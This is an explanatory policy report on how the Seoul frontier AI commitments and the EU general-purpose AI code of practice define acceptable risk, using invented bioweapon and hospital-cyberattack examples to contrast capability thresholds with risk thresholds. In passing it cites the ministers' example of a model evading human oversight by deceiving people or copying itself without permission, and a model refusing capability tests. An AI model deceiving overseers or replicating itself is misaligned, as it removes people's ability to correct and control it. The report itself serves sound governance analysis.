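# Risk-acceptance criteria in the Seoul frontier AI commitments and the EU general-purpose AI code of practice

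## What is a risk-acceptance criterion, and how does it differ from a capability threshold?

In risk management, a risk-acceptance criterion is a rule that an organisation sets in advance for deciding whether to take a risk. Aviation and nuclear power have long used numerical criteria. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites a US aviation standard under which the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. It also reports that the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Other criteria have no fixed number, such as the ALARP principle, which requires an operator to make a safety risk "as low as reasonably practicable".

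Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, have taken on a similar task under two voluntary texts. On 21 May 2024 the UK government announced that sixteen companies, including Google, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each company would publish a policy on severe risks and set thresholds for them. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), thirteen independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which was published on 10 July 2025. Developers can use the code to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most advanced models who sign its safety chapter commit to specifying when a risk is acceptable and deciding on that basis whether to proceed.

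Both texts centre on limits on risk, but developers' frameworks (their published policies for assessing and managing severe risks) mostly set capability thresholds. A capability threshold describes an ability that, once a model has it, triggers further assessment or safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues observe that these documents use capabilities as a proxy for risk, and the Frontier Model Forum, in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), had already found capability thresholds to be the most common type. The Forum is an industry body, so this is the industry's account of its own practice.

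The words "in advance" matter in the definition because a limit that a company picks after seeing the test results would hardly constrain it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers under the EU code choose for themselves how much risk to accept, but cannot loosen their criteria just before a release because they have fixed them beforehand.

### Risk, uplift and residual risk

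*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability that a harm occurs and the severity of that harm. A statement that covers only severity, such as "up to a thousand people could die", or only probability, such as "an attack is very unlikely", therefore doesn't give a level of risk.

An invented case makes the other terms easier to hold on to. A developer has trained a model and worries that someone could use it to make a biological weapon. The worry is a standard one in the field: the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes how models might lower the barriers to creating known or even novel biological threats. Suppose that 200 people a year would try to make and release a known agent, and that without the model each has a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding. With the model, and with no safeguards on it, the chance rises to three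 in 100,000. (All of these numbers are made up, and the real ones are much disputed.)

Uplift is how much using the model increases a person's chance of causing harm, here by two in 100,000 per attempt. With 200 attempts a year, the model adds an expected 0.004 successful attacks annually, or about one every 250 years. If each success kills 1,000 people, that is four expected deaths a year.

Now the developer installs filters that remove nine-tenths of the uplift. The added risk falls to 0.0004 attacks a year, or about one every 2,500 years. This is the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. Risk managers call the earlier figure, before safeguards, the inherent risk. It matters a great deal which of the two a developer's statement refers to, because a model that is dangerous without filters can be fairly safe with good ones.

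Measuring uplift also requires a baseline, and the same model can show large uplift against one baseline and almost none against another. The invented case compares the model with a world in which the attacker has textbooks and a search engine. Ziosi and colleagues found that some developers measured added risk against human performance, some against an earlier state of the world, and others against their own previous model or a competitor's.

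### Four kinds of statement

The developer in the invented case could write its rule in four ways.

| Kind of statement | Wording in the invented case | What it takes to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical risk level | "Release adds less than a one in 1,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people or more." | An estimate of probability and of deaths, with safeguards in place |
| Risk level in words | "The remaining risk of a biological attack is low." | Somebody's judgement of what "low" means |
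| Capability threshold | "The model can help a novice produce a known agent." | Tests of the model, perhaps trials with novices |
| Safeguard requirement | "Filters against requests for biological weapons must be active." | An inspection of the system as users meet it |

The numerical level specifies both the likelihood and the severity of the harm, so the developer decides by comparing its estimate with the limit. At 0.004 attacks a year, the bare model carries four times the permitted risk of 0.001; with filters, it falls below the limit. The rule doesn't specify how the developer must meet the limit. It could filter requests, restrict access to vetted laboratories or hold the model back, and any of these would satisfy the rule. The rule also doesn't specify how sure the developer must be of its estimate. If the number of people who would try is somewhere between 20 and 2,000, the residual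 risk is between 0.00004 and 0.004 attacks a year, a range that includes the limit. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) warns that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may span a very broad range and give no clear line.

A commitment to "low" residual risk rightly concerns the danger that remains, whatever the model can do and whatever filters it has, but it leaves readers to decide what counts as low. One assessor may call an annual risk of one in 2,500 low and another may call one in 250 low, and both will believe that the developer kept its commitment. If the framework attaches a number to the label, the statement becomes a numerical level. For harms whose severity is hard to quantify, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) gives a useful middle form, in which the developer describes a harmful scenario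 in words and sets a numerical bound on its probability. This also counts as a numerical level, because someone could in principle find that the probability exceeds the bound.

From here on, "risk threshold" means a risk-acceptance criterion stated as a level of risk, whether in numbers or in words. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term a little more narrowly, because it expects a risk threshold to come with a probability estimate and a magnitude of harm.

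A capability threshold is defined by a property of the model that the developer can test before release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, defines capability thresholds as points at which specific capabilities "would pose severe risk and require new mitigations". The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a system able to give clear instructions for synthesising highly lethal and transmissible pathogens.

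Such a threshold leaves out most of the calculation behind the risk figure, including the 200 attempts and the number of people who die once a novice has produced the agent. If 2,000 people tried instead, the risk would be ten times larger but the test result would be the same. Ziosi and colleagues argue that capability thresholds often neglect the threat landscape, and that it is harder to justify safeguards, or to judge how strong they need to be, when nothing ties them to a concrete scenario of harm. Wording a capability threshold in terms of uplift ("significant help to a novice") brings it closer to risk, but uplift is only one of the factors multiplied in the calculation.

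A safeguard requirement is a measure that must be in place, whatever level of risk remains afterwards. It is the easiest of the four to verify, since the filters are either on or off. But filters that remove one-tenth of the uplift count as "active" just as much as filters that remove nine-tenths, and with the weaker filters the developer in the example still adds 0.0036 attacks a year, more than three times the numerical limit. A performance standard helps, such as requiring the filters to stop 99 per cent of a set of test requests, but it also does not account for how many attackers there are or how much damage the successful ones do.

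Real frameworks mix these kinds of statement. A single passage might require that, once a model can help a novice produce a known agent, filters be active before release and a committee find the remaining risk low. That passage contains a capability threshold, a safeguard requirement and a verbal risk level. Which of them governs the release depends on what finding would stop it. If the committee cannot refuse release once the filters are on, the requirement that the risk be low has no effect on the decision. The classification therefore applies to individual statements and the decisions that depend on them, and a whole document seldom fits one category.

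Some proposals can produce either a risk threshold or a capability threshold, depending on how a developer applies them. The Frontier Model Forum describes "outcome-based" thresholds, under which a developer names an intolerable outcome, writes down scenarios that lead to it, and tests whether its model could uniquely enable one of them. The developer has set a risk threshold if it then states the highest probability of that outcome it will accept, but if it only tests for the enabling ability, it has set a better-explained capability threshold.

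The Seoul text uses "threshold" broadly. The copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, includes a closing note that allows companies to define thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or deployment context. A company can therefore meet the requirement to set a threshold without stating a level of risk.

### When a capability threshold decides

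A rule is a risk-acceptance criterion if it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and a capability threshold if it is defined by what a model can do, so the same rule can be both. "We will not release a model that can help a novice produce a known agent" is both, because the test result settles the release decision. "If the model can help a novice, we will run more tests" is a capability threshold but not a risk-acceptance criterion, because the decision still depends on some further rule.

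When a developer uses a capability threshold to decide whether risk is acceptable, the threshold implies a risk tolerance without stating it, a possibility that Raman and colleagues also describe. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), part of the advocacy group's assessment of AI developers, treats Anthropic's capability thresholds as the upper bound of risk that the company considers acceptable to manage under its existing safeguards. It also notes that Anthropic had not explained how it defined those thresholds. Without that explanation, outsiders cannot infer from the capability described what probability of harm the company was willing to tolerate.

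Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argued in 2024 that risk thresholds and capability thresholds can both serve as acceptance criteria, but compute thresholds cannot. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training, and its proper use is to pick out which models deserve a closer look. The EU's rules use one this way. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) explains that the code's safety chapter covers models deemed to pose systemic risks, which in 2025 were those trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetical steps). According to the Frontier Model Forum, compute thresholds should be used only for this first selection because better algorithms can make a smaller model dangerous, while a large model may have only benign abilities. In the invented case, the developer could use a compute threshold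 to decide whether to run the biological tests, but not to decide what to do with the results.

Under this scheme, a developer can use a risk threshold directly or indirectly. To use it directly, the developer estimates the risk, compares it with the threshold, adds safety measures if the estimate is too high, and repeats the comparison. Most other industries use risk thresholds this way. To use it indirectly, the developer works out beforehand where to set the capability threshold based on the risk threshold.

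The invented numbers illustrate the indirect route if we work backwards from the limit. The limit is 0.001 added attacks a year and 200 people would try, so the developer can allow an uplift of at most 0.001 divided by 200, or five in a million per attempt. The developer then asks biologists what a model would have to do to raise a novice's chance of success by that much, and uses their answer as the capability threshold. The same calculation shows how strong the safeguards must be. Without them, the model gives an uplift of twenty in a million, so the filters must remove at least three-quarters of it.

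Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend that companies define risk thresholds as the foundation, use them to help set capability thresholds, and for now base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. They would give risk thresholds a more direct role if risk estimates improve, and they think regulators are ultimately better placed than companies to set them. Raman and colleagues summarise the argument as one for defining thresholds primarily in terms of risk. This summary is right that risk is the foundation, but it is misleading about decisions, which Koessler and her co-authors would for now base mostly on capability thresholds.

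*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* proposes a similar order. The developer first models the risk and defines its tolerance, then derives thresholds for risk indicators (measurements of the model) and control indicators (measurements of the safeguards). It can do all of this before training ends. The Frontier Model Forum also favours capability thresholds for now, as a compromise between what is easy to measure and what matters, and expects risk thresholds to offer a more direct basis once robust estimation methods exist. But it leaves open how to use the different kinds of threshold together. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung treat that question as central, and argue that a capability threshold is justified by a level of risk that somebody has already chosen. If a developer publishes only the capability threshold, readers cannot tell whether it chose that level privately or never chose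 one.

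## What did developers promise at the Seoul summit?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments have eight numbered paragraphs. Paragraphs I to V set out how a company should assess severe risks, what limits it should set and what it should do when a model reaches one. Paragraphs VI to VIII cover accountability and openness. The pledge is voluntary and carries no penalty for breaking it, but each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, in France, showing how it had met the commitments.

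### Paragraphs I to V

In paragraph I, companies promise to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider what a model can do, the context in which people will use it, and how well the safeguards work, so tests of the model's abilities are not enough on their own. They should also consider results from outside evaluators and their home governments, again "as appropriate".

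In paragraph II, companies promise to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They also promise to check whether a model has crossed a threshold and to monitor how close it is. The words "unless adequately mitigated" mean that a threshold can refer to inherent risk, which is the risk before safeguards. The developer in the invented case could call the risk from its unfiltered model intolerable and still release the filtered version.

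Under the same paragraph, a company should set its thresholds with input from trusted actors, including its home government where appropriate, and in line with international agreements that its government has joined. The company should also explain how it decided on the thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk. A good explanation would reveal a lot about the company's tolerance for risk. A developer can hardly explain why it set a threshold at helping novices, rather than at helping trained biologists, without discussing how many people might then attempt an attack and how much harm they would do.

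Under paragraph III, companies describe how they will choose and apply safeguards to keep risks within the thresholds. The examples are changes to a system's behaviour and strong security for unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. (A thief who has the weights can run the model without the developer's filters.)

In paragraph IV, companies promise to set out what they will do if a model's risks meet or exceed the thresholds. They will continue to develop and deploy it "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". In the extreme, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risks below them. In paragraph V, they promise to take account of new standards and science and to keep investing in their ability to meet these commitments.

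The promise not to deploy drew the most attention. In the UK Government's press release of 21 May 2024, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the companies' commitments to halt models that present extreme risks until they can make them safe, and added that regulation would have to accompany a voluntary pledge. A day later, in the government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, technology secretary Michelle Donelan described the companies' task as setting "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models". Her description fits paragraph IV if the thresholds are levels of risk, but the pledge doesn't require them to be.

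### Residual risk compared with what?

To follow paragraph IV, a company has to compare the residual risk with its threshold. The comparison is straightforward when the threshold is a level of risk, like the numerical limit in the invented case.

However, the closing definitions in AGORA's copy are broad enough to include capability thresholds. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at the ability to help a novice produce a known agent. Its model has this ability, so the developer adds filters. It then has to decide whether the residual risk is "below" the threshold, but the two cannot be compared, because residual risk is an amount of expected harm and an ability is something a model either has or lacks.

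The rule can be read in several ways. The strictest reading requires the developer to withhold any model that has the ability, whatever its safeguards. That reading is hard to reconcile with the phrase "unless adequately mitigated" in paragraph II.

A more natural reading applies the threshold to the whole system that users interact with. The commitments refer throughout to "a model or system", so the developer could test whether a novice still gets the dangerous help once the filters are on. Under this reading, a release could fail the test. Like any capability threshold, it still doesn't account for the number of attackers or deaths.

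On the most permissive reading, the threshold is only a trigger. Once a model has the specified ability, the developer applies a list of safeguards and then judges whether the risk is adequately mitigated. That judgement must rest on some further standard, but the developer need not publish it as a level of risk, and the words "if they assess" leave the judgement to the company.

The definition may be broad so that it would fit existing frameworks. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, the commitments drew inspiration from frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. METR found in August 2024 that every policy it had studied used capability thresholds. If the Seoul text had required thresholds to be set as levels of risk, the companies with the most developed frameworks would probably have had to rewrite them.

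One condition applies to every kind of threshold: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." The text does not specify who should be able to make that assessment. A threshold that only the company's own staff can check might meet the condition, but one too vague for anyone to check would not. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve published frameworks and found that vague commitments made it hard to tell whether companies had kept them. That finding concerns commitments in general, but it suggests that some frameworks have trouble meeting this condition too.

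### What a signatory could publish

A company could keep to the letter of the pledge with a framework that describes the level of risk it will accept only as "acceptable". The company would name a few dangerous capabilities, explain with example scenarios why it chose them, and describe its tests for them. It would list the safeguards that apply once a model has one of the capabilities, and promise to stop if its own staff conclude that the safeguards are insufficient. It would not have to give a probability or a number of deaths, or explain how much remaining risk it accepts.

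The checklist below covers what a compliant framework must contain. The right-hand column shows where the wording gives companies room.

| A compliant framework contains | Paragraph | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A method for assessing risk across a model's life, including before deployment | I | Whether outsiders take part in the assessment |
| Thresholds for intolerable severe risk | II and closing definitions | Whether they are levels of risk, capabilities or something else |
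| A way to check whether a model has crossed a threshold, and how close it is | II and closing definitions | Who does the checking |
| An explanation of how the company chose its thresholds, with examples of intolerable situations | II | How much detail to give; the verb is "should" |
| Safeguards that keep risk within the thresholds, including security for model weights | III | How strong the safeguards must be |
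| A process for models that reach a threshold, under which work continues only if residual risk stays below it | IV | How the company judges residual risk |
| A commitment not to develop or deploy if safeguards cannot keep risk below the thresholds | IV | What shows that safeguards "cannot" do so |
| Named roles and responsibilities, and regular review | V and VI | How independent the reviewers are |
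| An account of how outsiders are involved | VIII | Everything, since the wording is "how, if at all" |

Some published frameworks lack items central to the commitments. METR compared twelve frameworks in December 2025 and found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. It found all three in the frameworks of only six companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. A framework without capability thresholds could still comply by using another kind of threshold. Omitting conditions for halting either deployment or development is harder to excuse, because the natural reading of "not to develop or deploy" covers both.

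The introduction to the commitments also allows for companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to evolve as the science does, provided companies explain the changes publicly. This could mean that companies may improve their methods while the eight promises stand. It could also mean that the promises themselves may change, since those paragraphs detail the approaches that can evolve.

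In 2026 it became important whether the promises in paragraph IV are fixed or open to revision. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached red lines, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. A company that will proceed with a model above its own threshold has broken the promises if they are fixed, but may have stayed within the text if they can be revised and it published the change and its reasons. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that its reviewers include prominent advocates who share this concern. The index's grades therefore call for some care, though readers can check changes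 in the published frameworks themselves.

### Who signed, and who published

The sixteen original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Four more joined shortly before the deadline. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, MLex (2025) reported that the British government had added NVIDIA, the Californian company Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI to the list.

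The version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* closest to the deadline lists eleven companies with published frameworks, though xAI's was still a draft. METR's December 2025 list adds NVIDIA, bringing the total to twelve out of twenty companies.

| Status | Original signatories | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Framework on METR's early list | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (draft) | Magic |
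| Framework added by December 2025 | None | NVIDIA |
| Published a different kind of document | IBM (summary of existing governance practices), Samsung (framework for on-device AI) | None |
| No framework by December 2025 | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | 01.AI, MiniMax |

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the sixteen original companies just after the summit. It found that ten had failed to fulfil at least one component of the pledge, and gave six of them an F. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, uses the same tracker and reports that six companies fully met the commitments, four partly met them and six fell short. This fits METR's list, on which ten of the original sixteen had published a framework and six had not.

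The Midas Project's grades for quality depend more on judgement than its count of missing documents does. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-minus, and the group considered the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. Since the Seoul text allows many kinds of threshold, a company could deserve that criticism and still have met the pledge's literal terms.

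The most recent information covers only some of the signatories. On 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its index of nine companies, Mistral and Zhipu (by then called Z.ai) still had not published a framework, more than a year after the deadline. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts such as its own, and that businesses using its open-weight models can build in the safety controls they need. Mistral was responding to the index as a whole, but its argument would be a weak excuse for the missing framework. The Seoul text makes no exception for open models, and Meta had also released open models but still published a framework.

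None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Seventeen Chinese companies have, however, signed similar domestic AI Safety Commitments (*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus*, 2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found their wording close to the Seoul text on testing for severe threats, openness about capabilities and internal organisation. Those similarities do not include a threshold for intolerable risk, the part of the Seoul pledge most relevant to this report.

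### The governments' own pledge on thresholds

On 22 May 2024, the day after the companies' announcement, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on thresholds with companies, civil society and academics. Together they were to identify thresholds at which "the level of risk" from a frontier model would be severe without appropriate safeguards, and to define capabilities that could pose severe risks. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Their Seoul Ministerial Statement appears in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

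The statement therefore separates levels of risk from capabilities more clearly than the companies' text does. The ministers gave examples of capabilities but not of levels of risk. They recognised that severe risks could come from a model that meaningfully helps non-state actors to develop or use chemical or biological weapons, or from one that evades human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or replicating itself without permission.

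Even a finished set of government thresholds for "severe" risk would have established only when developers need safeguards, and not how much risk may remain once those safeguards are in place. The ministers left that second decision open, and Donelan likewise distinguished between countries deciding when risks become severe and companies deciding when not to release a model.

Shared thresholds would also have left out China, which took part in the Seoul summit but is not on the UK Government's list of signatories to the ministerial statement. The Chinese company Zhipu had, however, signed the companies' pledge.

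The Paris summit in February 2025 did not produce the thresholds. Its closing statement noted the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits but set no limits. ITU's account of the summit series, from later that year, mentions the Bletchley and Seoul declarations and the companies' commitments but no thresholds agreed by governments. The evidence on the role of the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, is indirect. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta individually to make the thresholds in their frameworks measurable, which suggests that New Delhi had not produced a common standard for them to adopt.

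This left a gap in paragraph II, under which companies' thresholds should align with relevant international agreements. The agreements that the ministers cited, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, prohibit weapons but do not set an acceptable probability that a commercial product will help somebody make one. The official guidance on thresholds cited in METR's December 2025 comparison comes instead from the EU code and California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to describe how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

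Later voluntary agreements concentrated on other measures. In September 2026 six companies that had signed the Seoul commitments, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, joined a White House accord. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee. Auditors could establish whether a company's controls work, but they would need a limit from somewhere else to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In November 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

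## What does the EU code require before release, and who checks it?

Unlike the Seoul pledge, the EU code is backed by a law, the AI Act. Article 55 of the Act requires companies that put models with systemic risk on the EU market, which the Act calls providers, to test those models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The code's Safety and Security chapter adds a rule for deciding when a risk is acceptable, which the article lacks, and turns the article's general duties into a series of steps ending in a decision about release.

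Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that declines must still comply with Article 55 and show how it does so. UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*, a law firm's guide to the code, says that signing brings a presumption of compliance and that the Commission has announced stricter controls for companies that do not sign. The chapter's opening, however, states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act.

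By February 2026 the code had 29 signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). Mistral also signed, although it had published no framework under the Seoul pledge. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta had published a framework after Seoul, but on 18 July 2025, eight days after the code came out, it announced that it would not sign.

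### From a scenario to an estimate

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires a full risk assessment at least once before a model goes on the market. The signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and determines whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. Between full assessments, it runs less intensive tests at trigger points it has chosen beforehand, such as a certain amount of training compute or a new stage of development.

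Cyber offence is a good risk to follow through these steps because it is one of four that the chapter requires every signatory to consider. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The Act also mentions models' offensive cyber capabilities, including the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, as Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* points out.

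Suppose a developer has trained a model that is good at finding flaws in software. (The developer and its numbers below are invented.) Under Measure 2.2, it writes scenarios for how the model could cause large-scale harm. In one, a criminal group uses the model to find an unknown flaw in software that many European hospitals run, and locks the hospitals out of their records until they pay. The developer chooses the number of scenarios and their level of detail, but both must be "appropriate".

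The developer then gathers evidence. Some of it is not specific to the model, such as records of past attacks or forecasts of how the field will develop. The rest comes from tests of the model, which must be at least state of the art and include open-ended probing for unexpected abilities. The developer might measure how many flaws the model finds unaided, or how much better amateurs do with it than without it. The developer then uses the scenarios and test results to model how an attack would unfold.

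Measure 3.4 then requires the developer to "estimate the probability and severity of harm", which goes further than a capability test. The estimate can take many forms. The chapter's examples are a single score such as "moderate", a pair of verbal ratings such as "unlikely" and "high", and numerical ranges for probability and for damage in euros.

For the hospital scenario, the developer could describe the risk as "unlikely, high impact". Or it could estimate a 4 to 8 per cent chance of such an attack each year and damage of €500 million to €1 billion, which gives an expected loss of €20 million to €80 million a year. The measure accepts either format, though the methods behind both must also be at least state of the art. With the second version, an insurer or a regulator could dispute the 8 per cent or the €1 billion upper limit on damage.

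To judge whether a risk is acceptable, a developer needs to estimate it and decide how much risk is too much. A developer can calculate that its model adds €80 million of expected damage a year without having decided whether that amount is acceptable.

### Tiers and the safety margin

The code bases that decision on systemic risk tiers, which Measure 4.1 requires signatories to define for each risk. The tiers must be measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities", and they "may additionally incorporate" a model's propensities (what it tends to do, as opposed to what it can do), estimates of risk or other suitable metrics. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached. If tiers don't suit a risk, a signatory may use other criteria, unless the risk is cyber offence or one of the other three specified risks.

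The developer's cyber tiers might look like this:

| Tier | What the model can do | Safeguards the framework would require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guide a user through known attacks with existing tools | Training to refuse harmful requests |
| 2 | Find and exploit unknown flaws in common software under an expert's direction | Filters on requests and answers, monitoring of accounts, protection of the weights against criminal groups |
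| 3 | Carry out a whole attack on a well-defended network without human help | Access for vetted security teams only, protection of the weights against states |

The middle column lists capability thresholds, and the right-hand column lists safeguard requirements. Under Measure 1.1, the signatory's framework must include both, justify the criteria and explain how the company will use them. It must also forecast when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, and describe whether and how governments or other outsiders influence the decision to proceed. The table does not give a level of risk, and the definition of tiers does not require one.

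CSET observes that providers cannot adjust their tolerance just before a release, but the code leaves them some room to do so. A signatory must confirm its framework before it puts the model on the market, but can do so as late as two weeks beforehand. It may also update the framework "as appropriate", as long as it records what it changed and why and gives the new version to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these rules, within five business days. A company that loosened its criteria shortly before a launch would also have to justify the new ones.

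When the signatory applies its criteria, it must include a safety margin that allows for uncertainty and change in the sources of risk, the assessment and the safeguards. Suppose Tier 2 begins when a model solves 50 out of 100 hacking tasks, and the new model solves 42. The developer's past tests have underestimated scores by up to six points because outside users found better ways of prompting the model. The developer also expects new software tools to add five points within months of release. Adding these eleven points brings the score to 53, so the developer treats the model as Tier 2 and applies that tier's safeguards.

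The chapter requires only that the margin be "appropriate" and gives no method for setting it, so two companies with the same test result could place their models in different tiers. Some of the choices that go into the margin are easy to miss. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) describes one from the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the document that reports the model's safety tests. The model sometimes refused a task meant to measure its abilities, and OpenAI counted those refusals as successes. This treats the model as able but unwilling, which reduces the chance of missing a dangerous ability but sometimes means reporting one that isn't there. Martino Lena considers the choice defensible but points out that the card presents it like any other technical detail.

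### Proceeding, and giving reasons

Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to proceed with developing, marketing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or the signatory can foresee that they soon will be, it must make them acceptable before proceeding. It must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and it can keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it "as necessary".

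In the cyber case, after a Tier 2 result, the developer can still install its filters, test them by attacking them, and then reassess the risk. It may also limit who can use the model, and the chapter lists this kind of staged access among its examples of safeguards. Mondaq compares this with Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, to selected and vetted partners.

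Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, has said that a company should not put a system on the market if it says the system is very dangerous, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. She added that companies' claims of danger could be marketing. Taken literally, this simpler rule would keep a model off the market because of the risk it poses before safeguards are applied. The code permits a model that would be very dangerous without safeguards, so long as the provider can justify the risk that remains once they are in place.

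The signatory gives that justification in the Model Report, which it creates for the AI Office before release. Measure 7.2 requires "a detailed justification" of why the risks are acceptable, including details of the safety margins. The report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. In the hospital scenario, one might be that somebody publishes a reliable way around the filters. The report must also explain how the signatory reached its decision, including any part that outsiders played.

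Measure 7.3 adds the evidence: the risk estimates, the results of all relevant tests and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each of them. It also requires a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when testers draw out everything the model can do. An official who reads the report should therefore be able to see both the inherent and the residual risk, at least in whatever form the company chose to express them. (A provider can take a shorter route for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed.)

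### Does the justification need a level of risk?

The code requires signatories to include capabilities in their definitions of risk tiers, but makes risk estimates optional. Yet the same measure requires a signatory to justify how its use of the tiers "ensures" that each systemic risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable. It is debatable whether a company can justify this without stating how much risk it accepts.

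On one reading, a company cannot call a risk acceptable until it has decided how much risk is too much, because accepting a risk means accepting some probability of some harm. The chapter's wording gives this reading some support. The acceptance decision must take account of the risk analysis, which includes an estimate of probability and severity, and that estimate would be of little use without a limit to compare it with. The safety margin must also allow for users getting around filters, which greatly affects how much risk remains but not what the model can do without them. The reference to "overall" risk is even harder to satisfy with capabilities alone, because a developer's cyber and biological tiers have no common unit and so cannot be added together.

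Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, reads the chapter in roughly this way, describing the pre-determined criteria as "setting the overall level of acceptable risk for market release". But the firm also says developers quantify the safety margin, which the text doesn't require, so its summary may make the chapter sound more exact than it is.

The other reading starts from the word "may". If risk estimates are an optional part of the tiers, a signatory that omits them still complies, and reading them into the justification as a requirement would make the option pointless. On this view, the company can base its whole justification on capabilities and safeguards. It can argue that its model adds almost no risk because it finds no flaws that free tools would miss. For a stronger model, it can say that in tests with filters on, attackers got no more help from it than from a Tier 1 model. It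 can address overall risk by making the same kind of argument for each of the four specified risks and any others it has identified.

The second reading fits the definition of tiers better, and it works well for weak models. If a model can't do anything dangerous, its provider doesn't have to decide how much danger to tolerate. The reading is harder to apply to strong models, because the argument then depends on safeguards. If the developer's filters stop 97 of 100 test attacks, somebody has to decide whether three failures are too many, and the test score alone isn't enough to decide that. A company may make that judgement without writing it down, but its justification is then incomplete.

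So the code probably requires the companies whose models matter most to state a level of acceptable risk, though not necessarily as a number. Measure 3.4 allows a risk estimate in words, such as "unlikely, high impact", and a company could state the highest risk it accepts in the same terms. That would be a risk threshold, though a vague one. A signatory that gives only tiers and safeguards can still claim to have followed the letter of the code, and the AI Office decides whether its justification is good enough.

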